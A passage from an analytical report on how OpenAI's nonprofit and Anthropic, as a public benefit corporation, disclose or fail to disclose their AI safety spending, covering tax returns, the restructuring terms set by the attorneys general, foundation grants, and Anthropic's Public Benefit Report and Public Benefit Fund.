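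The only dollar amount in the 2023 list is the "over $15M of financial support" that OpenAI reported providing to nonprofits, research and other social causes, in grants and in credits for using its models. That is more than five times the nonprofit's total expenses for the year, so most of it must have come from the company. The amount doesn't measure safety spending, since the recipients had many purposes. It also depends on how the credits were valued, and a company that gives away the use of its own models decides what value to report.

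For 2024 the company's safety work takes up more of the description. OpenAI listed:

- the Safety and Security Committee, a group that oversees safety measures for its models and that spent 90 days drawing up recommendations;
- deliberative alignment, a training method that teaches a model the text of its safety rules and has it reason about them;
- two papers on red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weak points, one on outside testers and one on automating the work;
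- early testing of Sora, its video model, by experts in misinformation, hateful content and bias.

Each of these cost money in salaries, computing or fees to testers, but OpenAI gave no amount for any of them. The only expense listed beside the text is $7,672,066, almost all of which went to universities and charities.

OpenAI credited the nonprofit with forming the Safety and Security Committee. Its chair, Zico Kolter, was a director of the nonprofit. The return shows that in 2024 he received nothing from the nonprofit and $53,494 from related organisations. The other paid directors were also paid only by related organisations. The nonprofit could therefore claim a safety committee at almost no expense to itself. Kolter's pay can't be counted as safety spending either, because the return doesn't separate his committee work from his other board duties.

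The description isn't false, since a parent organisation can reasonably report what its subsidiaries achieved, and the wording attributes most of the list to the for-profit companies. But quoting the return as evidence that the nonprofit pays for safety is misleading, because the nonprofit paid for outside research and the company paid for nearly everything else on the list.

### Unaudited accounts and a $14.7 million balance sheet

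The outside check on the nonprofit's accounts became weaker in 2024. For 2020 and 2023, OpenAI reported that an independent accountant had audited consolidated financial statements that included the nonprofit. For 2024, it reported that an accountant had "compiled or reviewed" the statements but not audited them. The form combines compilations and reviews in one question, so readers can't tell whether the accountant reviewed the statements or only compiled them.

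An audit may not have seemed worth the fee for a charity with one employee and $14 million in cash. But consolidated statements combine a parent's accounts with those of the companies it controls, so the audit for 2023 presumably covered the laboratory too, which makes its loss more significant. The return did not make those statements public. In 2020 OpenAI still wrote that documents such as its financial statements were "available upon request". By 2023 it had changed this to "No documents available to the public except as required by law", and it used the same words for 2024.

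Oversight did improve. In 2018 no committee was responsible for overseeing the audit, but an audit committee made up entirely of independent directors reviewed and approved the 2024 return before it was filed. Their approval provides some assurance, though it doesn't replace an outside check.

The balance sheet shows even less of the organisation than the expenses do. At the end of 2024 the nonprofit reported total assets of $14,665,036, nearly all of it cash, and left the lines for investments empty. Ten months later, when OpenAI restructured, the nonprofit's stake in the company was worth about $130 billion, almost 9,000 times the total assets it had reported.

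This isn't necessarily an error. The restructuring had turned an unusual claim on future profits into ordinary shares, which are much easier to value, and the company had grown. Balance sheets also often record an asset at what the owner put in rather than what a buyer would pay. Still, someone who used the 2024 return to judge how much the nonprofit could afford to spend on safety would have got the order of magnitude badly wrong.

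### The missing word "safely"

The part of the 2024 return that attracted the most comment was OpenAI's mission statement. On the 2023 return, OpenAI gave its mission as building general-purpose AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It also described a goal of developing and responsibly deploying "safe AI technology". On the 2024 return, OpenAI removed the references to safety and financial return and gave its mission in one sentence, as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity".

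Critics infer that safety has become less important relative to profit at OpenAI. They include Alnoor Ebrahim, a management scholar at Tufts University who compared the two returns for The Conversation. The timing supports their inference, because Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed the 2024 return on 17 November 2025, less than three weeks after the nonprofit changed its name as part of the restructuring. The old sentence was also a formal statement of the charity's purpose, which an officer had signed under penalties of perjury.

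OpenAI may have wanted the mission statement in its tax return to match the one it used everywhere else. The new sentence is almost the same as the mission in the Charter it published in 2018. The 2024 program description also still ends with a commitment to "safe, effective, and productive general-purpose artificial intelligence", as the 2023 one did. Together, these are fairly good evidence against a deliberate attempt to delete safety from the return.

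The change in the mission statement's wording is almost worthless as evidence about safety spending. In 2020, when the statement included a wish to help the world "build safe AI technology", none of the nonprofit's grants named AI safety. Grants naming AI safety totaled $333,333 in 2023, when the statement still included "safely", and $6,260,333 in the return that omitted the word. These grants increased when the word was removed, but that doesn't mean the removal caused the increase. The company's own safety spending could have risen or fallen in any of these years without appearing on the nonprofit's return.

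The mission's wording could also affect safety decisions. Not For Private Gain's *Update* (2026), from a coalition critical of the restructuring, says the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured a commitment from OpenAI that directors of the new company must consider only the mission when they make safety and security decisions. A mission that mentions safety would presumably give those directors a firmer instruction than one that only implies it. But neither version commits OpenAI to spending any particular amount.

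## What OpenAI must report since its October 2025 restructuring

OpenAI formed OpenAI Group PBC on 28 October 2025 by filing its certificate of incorporation in Delaware. In December 2024, OpenAI had proposed a company that the nonprofit would no longer control. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, pushed it to keep the nonprofit in charge. They let the revised plan proceed only after OpenAI accepted conditions, some of which require it to disclose information that tax and company law do not.

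The OpenAI Foundation received about 26 percent of the company's common stock, worth roughly $130 billion at the time. Microsoft holds about 27 percent, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company*, and SoftBank, employees and other investors hold the rest. The Foundation controls the company through a special class of stock, Class N, which gives the Foundation's board the sole power to appoint the company's directors, as well as the power to remove them. The other stockholders can remove directors only by a two-thirds vote, and no more than a third of the company's board in any twelve months. These details come from Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), in which the coalition compared the final deal with OpenAI's first proposal.

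The Safety and Security Committee stayed with the Foundation. It can order the company to reduce a risk or stop the release of a model, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Such an order could cost the company a lot of money, but the committee's listed powers don't include setting or publishing a safety budget.

### What the attorneys general required

OpenAI set out its commitments in a memorandum of understanding with the California Attorney General (2025). The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and Not For Private Gain's comparison of the two documents show that Delaware's conditions largely match these commitments. The table lists the California terms under which someone receives information.

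| Term | Who receives the information | Must the public see it? | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on the company's progress toward its mission, at least yearly | Anyone | Yes | Mission, with no required figures |
| Publication of the OpenAI Charter | Anyone | Yes | Principles |
| Meetings with a Foundation board committee twice a year and with senior company staff every quarter | Attorney general | No | Operations and progress toward the mission |
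| The contract that gives the safety committee its approval right, and any material changes to it | Attorney general | No | Safety decisions |
| Advance notice of material changes to the safety committee's authority | Attorney general | No | Safety decisions |
| 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change in the company's control or mission, a cut in its own Class N rights, or a headquarters move out of California | Attorney general | No | Governance |
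| Everything the company's board regularly receives, plus anything else it receives on safety and security | Chair of the safety committee | No | Whatever reaches the board, probably including budgets |
| Access to the company's research, models and staff, free of charge | Foundation | No | Research and support |

None of these terms requires OpenAI to report how much it spends on safety. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, is the person most likely to see a figure, because he receives what the board receives and company boards normally review budgets. But the memorandum doesn't require OpenAI to prepare a safety budget or Kolter to publish one.

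An attorney general could also ask at one of the quarterly meetings how much OpenAI spends on safety. OpenAI agreed to help set the agenda and to provide "timely information about its operations", which is broad enough to include spending. The memorandum doesn't provide for publishing the answer.

The memorandum has detailed rules only for the attorney general's own spending. If the office hires experts to review a transaction that requires 21 days' notice, the Foundation must reimburse the reasonable direct costs.

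Free access to the company's staff could make the Foundation's tax returns harder to interpret. The company must provide whatever services and resources the Foundation reasonably needs, and the Foundation's board decides what is reasonable if the two disagree. Donated services don't count as expenses on Form 990, so if ten safety researchers on the company's payroll worked for the Foundation for a year, their work would add nothing to the Foundation's reported spending.

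The yearly public report is the most promising term for an outsider, because an ordinary PBC could refuse to publish one. OpenAI promised "fully public reports at least annually that demonstrate its progress toward its mission", but *The State of Social Enterprise and the Law*, from New York University's Grunin Center, pointed out that the commitment names no metrics, no method for choosing them and no outside benchmark. The commitment also sets no date for the first report and doesn't require an accountant to check the reports. The first year after the restructuring ended on 28 October 2026.

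OpenAI could meet this commitment with a report that lists safety tests and new products but gives no dollar amounts. It could also include a table of safety spending by team. OpenAI decides what to include, and because it has to "demonstrate" progress, it has an obvious reason to pick numbers that make it look good.

### The first benefit statement

Like any other Delaware PBC, OpenAI Group PBC must also give its stockholders a benefit statement at least every two years. If the two years run from the day it filed its certificate, the first statement is due by 28 October 2027.

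Only stockholders are entitled to the statement. They are Microsoft, SoftBank, the other investors, employees who own shares and the Foundation. After OpenAI's planned listing, anyone could become entitled to it by buying a share.

When the restructuring took effect, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. Nearly everyone who would receive the statement for the Foundation would therefore already have been responsible for it at the company, and would learn little from it.

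OpenAI might use one document to meet both duties, but the benefit statement has to follow standards its board has adopted, while the public report can show progress by any standard OpenAI chooses. If OpenAI published the full benefit statement as one of its yearly reports, outsiders would at least learn which measures the board had chosen and whether any involved spending.

### The return for 2025

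The Foundation's tax return for 2025 was due in mid-November 2026, after the automatic extension. The New York Times obtained the return and reported on it on 1 December. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quoted the Times article. The figures that made news were about the Foundation's wealth.

| | 2024 return | 2025 return |
|---|---|---|
| Grants | $7.6 million | About $41 million |
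| Organisations that received them | 21 | More than 200 |
| Shares in the company | Investment lines left empty | About $140.2 billion |
| Rights to further shares | Investment lines left empty | About $26.8 billion |

The asset values are as of 31 December 2025 and come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). At those values, the Foundation is the largest charity in the United States by assets, ahead of the Gates Foundation and Harvard University.

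As part of the restructuring, the Foundation received a warrant, a right to additional shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. In November 2025 Not For Private Gain complained that OpenAI hadn't disclosed enough about the warrant for anyone to judge whether the Foundation had received a fair deal. The Foundation's tax return now values the warrant at $26.8 billion. That figure doesn't reveal the warrant's terms, and it is very uncertain because it depends on a tenfold rise in the share price. The public has it only because charities must report what they own on the tax form, which has no comparable question about safety.

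The Foundation's grants rose more than fivefold in 2025, to about $41 million, but the part for AI safety probably fell. In December 2025, the Foundation announced $40.5 million in grants to community nonprofits for AI literacy, civic engagement and economic opportunity, according to Granted AI, a website about grant funding. If the Foundation counted all of that in 2025, no more than about $1 million was left for anything else. Its safety grants in 2024 came to $6.3 million, counted broadly.

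This estimate depends on one secondary source and on when the Foundation recorded the community grants. It may have recorded some in 2026, in which case more of the 2025 money could have gone to safety. The number of recipients does fit the estimate, since $41 million divided among 200 organisations is about $205,000 each, which looks more like a fund for local charities than a research program. Readers can check the estimate against the return, which lists each grant and its purpose.

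As in earlier years, the Foundation's return does not include the company's own safety spending, so any change in grants between 2024 and 2025 reflects only a change in what the Foundation gave to outsiders.

### Form 990 or Form 990-PF

The nonprofit filed Form 990 as a public charity for every year up to 2024. It would have to switch to Form 990-PF, the return for private foundations, if it stopped passing the public support test.

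A charity that relies on donations generally passes the public support test if at least a third of its support over five years comes from the public. Ten percent can be enough if it also operates like a public charity in other ways. Growth in the value of a charity's shares doesn't count as support, so the $167 billion doesn't make the Foundation fail. Dividends would count as support but not as public support, making the test harder to pass. The Foundation's more immediate problem is that it receives very little from donors.

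A charity that passes in one year keeps its status through the next, even if it fails that year. A nonprofit that passed for 2024 would therefore still file Form 990 for 2025, so the Foundation's latest return is more likely to be on that form. Which form it will file for later years is less certain.

The form makes a real difference to what outsiders can learn:

| Information | Form 990 | Form 990-PF |
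|---|---|---|
| Grants to US organisations | Recipients named above $5,000 | Recipients named |
| Grants to foreign organisations | Listed by region | Recipients named |
| Grants approved but not yet paid | No separate list | Separate list |
| Companies that the filer controls | Schedule R | No equivalent schedule |
| Assets | Value in the accounts | Value in the accounts and market value |
| Large donors | Filer may withhold names | Names are public |

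Form 990-PF would be better for counting safety grants because it would list the foreign recipients that OpenAI's 2023 return left out and separate money the Foundation had paid from money it had only promised. But Form 990 includes Schedule R, which should show the Foundation's share of the company's income and assets if the Foundation controls the company under the IRS's test. It probably does, because its Class N stock carries the vote for directors, even though it owns far less than half of the company by value. OpenAI left the columns for those figures blank for 2024.

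The Foundation's status also affects how much it must distribute and how much of OpenAI it can own without penalty. A private foundation generally has to distribute about 5 percent of its investment assets every year. On $167 billion that would be roughly $8.4 billion, unless the Foundation could show that it holds the shares directly for its charitable work. A private foundation and its insiders also usually can't hold more than 20 percent of a company's voting stock for long without paying a penalty tax, and the Foundation holds 26 percent of the common stock and all the votes for the board. OpenAI therefore has strong reasons to keep the Foundation a public charity, which would leave the public without the more detailed list of grants that a private foundation must file.

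### Pledged, awarded and paid

In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation committed $25 billion to curing diseases and to "technical solutions to AI resilience". It set no end date and did not say how the money would be divided between the two. In March 2026 its chair, Taylor, wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that the Foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year in life sciences, jobs, AI resilience and community programs. That sum includes early spending from the $25 billion, so adding the two figures would count some money twice.

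"Expects to invest" is also softer than the wording used in the press. The Associated Press article *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs* (Beaty, 2026) described the announcement as a pledge to grant the money.

| Date | Purpose | Amount | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Curing diseases and AI resilience | $25 billion | Pledged, no end date |
| March 2026 | Life sciences, jobs, AI resilience, communities | At least $1 billion in a year | Pledged |
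| September 2026 | Public health data | More than $125 million | Awarded |
| October 2026 | 163 community nonprofits | $50 million | Awarded |
| October 2026 | City services, with the Rockefeller Foundation | $50 million | Announced, with a call for proposals |
| Eight months to December 2026 | All programs | $1 billion | Approved |
| Eight months to December 2026 | All programs | Several hundred million dollars | Paid |

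The last two rows come from *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. They suggest that the Foundation reached its $1 billion target in approved grants several months early, while more than half of the money may still have been in its own accounts. The first return to include these figures will be the one for 2026, which is due in May 2027 but could arrive as late as that November.

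Most of the announcements that give amounts are not about AI safety spending. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) describes the health grants, which pay for open scientific datasets on subjects such as how the body absorbs drugs. *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) covers unrestricted grants to social services, arts groups and local journalism. The joint program with the Rockefeller Foundation is meant to help cities improve public services with AI.

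The OpenAI Foundation lists AI Resilience as one of its three initial priority programs, but the March plan gave no amount for it. If the health, community and city grants in the other announcements are all part of the approved $1 billion, they account for up to about $225 million. That leaves around $775 million for resilience, jobs, an Alzheimer's program that began in April and anything else, and resilience could receive most of it or very little.

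Even an exact total for resilience wouldn't be a figure for AI safety. In March Taylor divided the program into three parts:

- the effects of AI on children and young people, including research on safeguards;
- biosecurity, meaning better detection and prevention of both natural and AI-enabled outbreaks;
- AI model safety, meaning independent testing, industry standards and basic research on preventing safety problems.

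The third part is clearly safety spending. The first partly is, since some of the money would go towards making AI products safer for children. Most biosecurity work is hard to count as safety spending, because an early-warning system for influenza doesn't make AI systems safer, even if it would be useful against an attack that used AI. Grants to improve disease detection and grants to test models for dangerous biological knowledge could both appear under "AI resilience".

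The meaning of "resilience" has also shifted. When OpenAI announced the $25 billion, The Philadelphia Inquirer described the resilience part as security work to protect power grids, banks, governments, companies and individuals from misuse of AI. Five months later, the initial priorities were children, biosecurity and model safety. A new program can reasonably change its priorities, but a total counted from October 2025 would mix the two definitions.

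Not For Private Gain raised a different concern about these grants. The Foundation might avoid funding the best technical safety research, because that research may find faults in OpenAI's own models, which would cost the company money. The group also worried about job training that taught people to use ChatGPT. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, now leads the resilience program. He has knowledge that an outside grantmaker would lack, but his ties to OpenAI also make the worry harder to dismiss. A list of recipients would help settle it by showing whether any money went to researchers who had criticised OpenAI's models.

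### Who watches the company

Some critics opposed the restructuring altogether. In *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, the advocacy group Public Citizen argued that OpenAI had been functioning as a for-profit company since at least November 2023, and urged the attorneys general to reject its plan. OpenAI (2025) had already answered an earlier petition in a May letter to California's attorney general, writing that it "is and will remain fully compliant with its legal obligations" and that many of the petition's legal arguments "collapse under a fair account of the facts". OpenAI's letter came five months before the final terms, so it doesn't address how well they would work.

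Not For Private Gain called the outcome a substantial improvement on OpenAI's first proposal, mainly because the company's directors must consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security. But it doubted that the Foundation could supervise the company while the same people ran both. Bartlett, an expert quoted in Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), also considered the overlap between the boards a big open question, though he thought the deal gave the safety committee a "pretty active role".

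Because the two boards overlap, if the company calculated its safety spending and the Foundation confirmed it, the confirmation would come largely from the directors who had approved the spending and wouldn't be an outside check. The attorneys general partly addressed this by requiring the Foundation to have at least two directors, including Kolter, who don't sit on the company's board, but gave OpenAI a year to comply. Directors who serve on both boards must also take yearly training on their separate duties, which the company's chief compliance officer provides with outside lawyers.

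Some documents that define the safety committee's powers aren't public. The memorandum refers to the nonprofit board's written decision of 15 September 2024 and to "current practice" before the restructuring. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to publish the 2024 decision. It also asked for full-time staff and consulting experts for the committee, since part-time directors can't realistically review the work of a company with thousands of employees.

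That staff budget would be a small but clear item of safety spending, and because the committee belongs to the Foundation, it could appear on a public tax return, depending on who pays. In 2024, all of Kolter's pay came from related organisations. The company must also lend staff for free, so the committee could have a large team while the Foundation reports almost no spending on it.

In response to critics, California Attorney General Rob Bonta promised "a close eye on OpenAI", and Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings said her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom". California can take a dispute over the memorandum to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and OpenAI can't end the agreement without the state's consent.

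The attorneys general have limited means of checking OpenAI's numbers. Jennings hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis for the original review, but the California memorandum requires the Foundation to pay for experts only when one of the listed governance changes comes up. For everything else, Bonta's office has to rely on its own staff and what OpenAI tells it. The memorandum states that the attorney general is "solely relying" on OpenAI's information and representations. The Grunin Center described oversight by attorneys general as limited by capacity, and Delaware's spokesperson told The Philadelphia Inquirer that such intervention "does not happen often". The attorneys general would probably notice if OpenAI tried to move the safety committee out of the Foundation, but they are much less likely to notice if the company cuts its safety researchers' computing budget by a third,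 because no term requires OpenAI to report the cut.

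## Anthropic's reports as a public benefit corporation

Anthropic has been a PBC since 2021 and never had a charity to convert, so no attorney general set terms for it as California's and Delaware's did for OpenAI. Most public information about how it pursues its stated benefit comes from documents it chose to publish. The main one is a Public Benefit Report, apparently first published in 2026.

### What was public before 2026

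For years, the incorporation certificates that Zach Stein-Perlman obtained from Delaware were the best evidence of Anthropic's legal purpose. They also set out the votes needed to change the powers of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that Anthropic created to elect some of its directors and hold the company to its purpose.

Anthropic has hardly changed its stated public benefit since the rewording after 2021 that Willison noticed. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share listing, still gives the company's purpose as to responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity.

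The rewording probably made little difference to spending. Neither version contains the word "safe", so critics can't accuse Anthropic of deleting it, as they did with OpenAI's mission statement. The 2021 wording named cultural, social and technological improvement, and a board might have felt obliged to measure each. The newer wording names no field but adds a time horizon, which gives directors a reason to consider harms that are decades away.

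*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compared Anthropic's purpose with those of Google DeepMind and OpenAI and found the three remarkably similar.

If the two-year deadline for benefit statements runs from its incorporation, Anthropic owed its stockholders one by 2023 and another by 2025. It may well have delivered both, but neither seems to be public. The web page for Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* links to the 2026 edition and no earlier one. In the foreword to the *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, wrote that the company "will" publish it annually, which suggests that this edition is the first.

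An earlier statement would be useful even without dollar amounts, because it would show which standards the board had adopted when Anthropic was smaller. Readers could then tell whether the company has since changed how it judges itself.

### Five pillars

Anthropic built the 2026 report around five "pillars", each of which describes a state of the world that it wants to bring about.

| Pillar | Aim, in brief | Pages |
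|---|---|---|
| 1. The technical problems of AI safety are solved | Developers can build and release powerful AI without severe, irreversible harm | 5–7 |
| 2. AI safety is a universal practice backstopped by law | Developers everywhere follow safe practices, under industry norms and regulation | 8–10 |
| 3. AI strengthens democracy and global stability | Democracies lead in AI and use it to serve the public and promote peace | 11–12 |
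| 4. AI expands prosperity and human flourishing | Economic growth lets every person pursue a good life | 13–14 |
| 5. AI's benefits are shared by everyone | Benefits and opportunities reach people everywhere | 15–16 |

If each chapter runs up to the next one in the table of contents, half of the twelve pages of assessment are about safety. That is more prominence than OpenAI ever gave safety in a tax return, though page counts are a poor guide to budgets.

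The names of the pillars are easy to misread because they describe goals in the present tense. The first, "The technical problems of AI safety are solved", describes what Anthropic hopes will become true. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) has a heading that negates it almost word for word, "The Technical Problems of AI Safety Are Not Solved".

The structure of the report fits section 366, Delaware's rule on benefit statements, quite well.

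| What a benefit statement must include | Closest match in the 2026 report |
|---|---|
| Objectives set by the board | The five pillars |
| Standards for measuring progress | The account of "how we define success" that the foreword promises |
| Objective facts based on those standards | The "concrete proof of our progress", also promised in the foreword |
| An assessment of success | The five chapters, under the heading "Our assessment" |

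The match is close enough that Anthropic probably wrote the report with the statute in mind. By law, the board has to adopt the objectives and standards, but the foreword doesn't make clear whether the "we" who define success are the directors or management.

Anthropic went further than section 366 requires by making its report public and promising one every year. But it made that promise in a foreword, which is weaker than a clause in its certificate or bylaws that would bind the company until formally amended. The promise is also weaker than OpenAI's promise of yearly public reports, which California can go to court to enforce.

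Standards based on spending are a slightly awkward fit for the pillars, because each pillar is an outcome, and the natural way to measure an outcome is to check what has happened. For the second pillar, that might mean counting the developers that publish safety policies or the countries that have passed laws. Those counts could rise in a year when Anthropic spent nothing on either, because legislatures and competitors make their own decisions. Amodei acknowledged the problem in the foreword, writing that Anthropic directly controls outcomes in some areas and in others can succeed only with partners.

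A spending measure would fit best under the first pillar. Nobody knows how close the technical problems are to being solved, so the share of research staff or computing devoted to them might be more informative than a progress score. Anthropic at least controls that share.

### Inputs and outputs

Spending is an input, along with staff time and computing, while papers, tests and discovered flaws are outputs. Outputs can show that useful work was done, but readers can't calculate spending from them without knowing how much each one cost to produce.

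The numbers in the foreword all measure outputs or describe how people have used Claude. Anthropic has announced some inputs separately, and the table lists both.

| Number | What it counts | Type | Connection with AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 33,000 | Critical and high-severity flaws that security workers found in software with Claude | Output | Indirect |
| 81,000 people in 159 countries | Claude users whom Anthropic asked what they wanted from AI | Output | Slight |
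| 25,000 | Pneumonia cases in a spike that dashboards made with Claude flagged in Burkina Faso | Output | None |
| Under an hour, down from up to a day | Time the World Health Organization's Africa office takes to write its Ebola situation report | Output | None |
| $200 million | Commitment to study and address AI's effects on workers | Input | None on a narrow definition |
| $40 million in total | Donations to Public First Action, an AI policy group | Input | Second pillar, if policy work counts |

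The 33,000 flaws are the nearest thing to a safety number in the foreword, but it is hard to infer a budget from them. If the computing cost $50 per flaw, the total was $1.65 million, and if it cost $5,000, the total was $165 million. Both unit costs are invented, but the cost could easily differ that much between a flaw in an obscure library and one in a web browser. Amodei also credited "cyberdefenders" with directing Claude, and if many of them worked for other organisations, part of the cost wasn't Anthropic's.

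Whether this work counts as safety spending also depends on the definition, since it used an AI system to make other software safe. It plainly benefits the public, and a company might reasonably file it under safety because attackers could have used similar models to find the same flaws. But someone who wanted to know how much Anthropic spends on keeping Claude under control would leave it out.

The 33,000 figure is publicly available, but it meets the other criteria for a verifiable figure less well. "Critical" and "high-severity" are standard grades in computer security, but somebody has to assign them. In his sentence, Amodei doesn't say which organisations searched for the flaws or over what period. An outsider could check individual flaws with the people who maintain the software, so the figure is easier to verify than a paragraph about responsible development.

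The two donations and commitments stated in dollars have clearer amounts but are less closely related to safety. The $200 million is for labour-market research and remedies. Anthropic presented the donation to Public First Action as a way to draw more attention to a policy debate that includes export controls on chips. Counting it as safety spending would mean accepting that tighter controls on chip exports make AI systems safer. Some people believe this, while others regard the controls as trade policy.

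### The Trust as a reader

Amodei wrote of Anthropic's progress that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith". Part of Anthropic's answer is to have the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust comment on the report. Their commentary is about two pages long and is the last chapter before the appendix.

The trustees have some independence. In a July 2026 announcement about the economist Ben Bernanke, Anthropic described the Trust as an independent check and said that trustees hold no equity in the company. The Trust is supposed to have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that its newest member is a physical scientist.

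The Trust also has more power than an ordinary commentator because it can elect and remove directors, which gives those directors good reason to answer its questions. If the trustees asked how many people worked on safety and how much computing power those people used, Anthropic could hardly refuse.

The same power makes the Trust part of the company's governance. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the Trust directly elects three of the seven directors and has a role in choosing a fourth. Those directors oversee the managers who wrote the report. If the report revealed that Anthropic had neglected safety, it would also reveal that the Trust's directors had let it happen. A safety budget consists largely of everyday decisions, and Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay that the Trust can't determine the everyday decisions of directors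 or management.

A commentary also differs from assurance, because trustees can write a thoughtful and even critical response to a report without checking a single figure against the payroll. The contents page lists no accountant's report. Companies that pay for assurance usually display it, so Anthropic probably didn't obtain any for the report as a whole.

People who had not written the 2026 report read it before publication, and they had no shares to protect. This is better than OpenAI Group PBC's current arrangement, in which most overseers sit on both boards, but it is not an outside check of any figure.

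### The Public Benefit Fund

On 18 October 2026, eight days before it filed its prospectus, Anthropic announced the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the company would commit 5 percent of its shares to the Fund, and its board could add another 2 percent for every 50 percent rise in the company's value above a set baseline. The plan needed stockholders' approval, which the headline of ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) omits.

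The size of the Fund depends on what "every 50% increase" means. If each step is half of the original baseline, the board could add shares when the company reaches 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3 times that baseline. If each step is half of the previous threshold, it could add them at 1.5, 2.25 and almost 3.4 times the baseline. The table shows the difference for a hypothetical baseline of $1 trillion.

| Company's value | Board adds nothing | Steps build on the last threshold | Steps are half the baseline |
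|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 5%, $50 billion | 5%, $50 billion | 5%, $50 billion |
| $1.5 trillion | 5%, $75 billion | 7%, $105 billion | 7%, $105 billion |
| $2 trillion | 5%, $100 billion | 7%, $140 billion | 9%, $180 billion |
| $3 trillion | 5%, $150 billion | 9%, $270 billion | 13%, $390 billion |

The first column of results matters because the board can choose whether to take the extra steps. A board under pressure from investors could leave the Fund at 5 percent forever without breaking its commitment.

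EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that Anthropic said the Fund and earlier pledges would together commit roughly 20 percent of its shares to public benefit. Since the Fund accounts for 5 percent, about three-quarters of the total must come from the earlier pledges. These presumably include the founders' promise to donate 80 percent of their wealth. That money is their own, and they will choose the vehicles through which any of it reaches the public.

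Anthropic chose to set up the Fund as a wholly owned limited liability company (LLC) over a 501(c)(3) charity. It said this would give "adjustability between different forms of giving", including large donations to traditional nonprofits and direct distributions to specific populations. It gave AI's disruption of work as an example of a problem that might need bolder approaches than it has tried so far.

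That is a respectable reason, because a charity has to spend its money on charitable purposes, and sending cheques to everyone in an occupation that AI has disrupted, rich or poor, might not qualify. An LLC can send those cheques, and it can also fund a university and invest in a business.

Another reason may be the 20 percent limit on how much of a company's voting stock a private foundation and its insiders can hold together. A charity that got nearly all its money from Anthropic would probably be a private foundation, and Anthropic's founders, who control 50.1 percent of the ordinary vote under the prospectus, would probably count as its insiders. If so, the foundation would be over the limit from the start and would eventually have to sell most of its shares.

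Whatever the motive, the choice has a large effect on public filing.

| | LLC that Anthropic owns | Private foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly public return | None | Form 990-PF |
| Names of grant recipients | Public if Anthropic or the recipients publish them | Public |
| Minimum yearly payout | None | About 5 percent of investment assets |
| Who controls the money | Anthropic, as owner | The foundation's board, for charitable purposes only |
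| Donations to political campaigns | Legal, but Anthropic has ruled out using the Fund's Anthropic shares for them | Banned |

An LLC with a single owner is normally a disregarded entity for tax purposes, as was the small company through which OpenAI's nonprofit managed its partnership. But the Fund's owner is an ordinary taxpayer, not a charity, so the return that covers the Fund is confidential.

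Outsiders could still work out some of the Fund's giving from recipients' filings. A US charity that received a grant would include it in its own public return, though only a private foundation would have to name the donor there. Payments to individuals, which are among the uses Anthropic suggested, would not appear in any such return. If OpenAI's nonprofit had been an LLC inside the company, outsiders could not have added up its $6.3 million of safety grants for 2024 unless OpenAI had published the list.

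The ownership also affects what "committed" means, because a company that moves its own shares to a wholly owned subsidiary has not yet given anything away. Under US accounting rules, shares that a subsidiary holds in its parent don't count as outstanding in the group's accounts, so the transfer itself would create no expense. The group would record an expense when the Fund gave shares or money to somebody outside. The Fund therefore adds a stage before the pledged, awarded and paid stages distinguished for the OpenAI Foundation, in which the donor has set the shares aside but still owns the organisation that holds them.

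EconoTimes reported that, as of 21 October, Anthropic had not yet disclosed who would oversee the Fund or receive its support. A charity would have had to give the IRS these details when it applied for tax exemption, though a company about to list its shares may have had good reasons to announce the plan before settling them.

### Safety research with a commercial value

Even a complete public list of the Fund's grants would leave out most of Anthropic's safety spending. The company said in the same announcement that it keeps research on AI safety and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) in-house because this work has "both a public benefit component and for-profit value".

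This is an unusually direct acknowledgement that safety research can also improve the product. Anthropic could count the full cost of such research as safety spending, reasoning that the work would be worth doing for safety alone, or it could count only the part it would not have paid for if it didn't care about safety. The second number might be far smaller, and no accountant could verify it, because it depends on what Anthropic would have done in that hypothetical case.

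Anthropic's philosophy further broadens what can count as safety spending. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes the founders' belief that the company can lead on safety only if it also leads in technical development and commercialisation. Anthropic similarly says in its account of the Trust that effective safety research depends on building frontier models, and that commercial success helps pay for them.

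Someone who took this reasoning literally could count the training of every new Claude model as safety research spending. The upper limit on safety spending would then be close to the company's total costs, which were about $34.5 billion in the first nine months of 2026, based on the revenue and operating loss that Lévesque cites from the prospectus. The lower limit would be the pay and computing costs of a few research teams. Anthropic hasn't proposed the wide definition, which would be unreasonable, but its reasoning shows why readers learn so little from a bare statement that a company spends a lot on safety.

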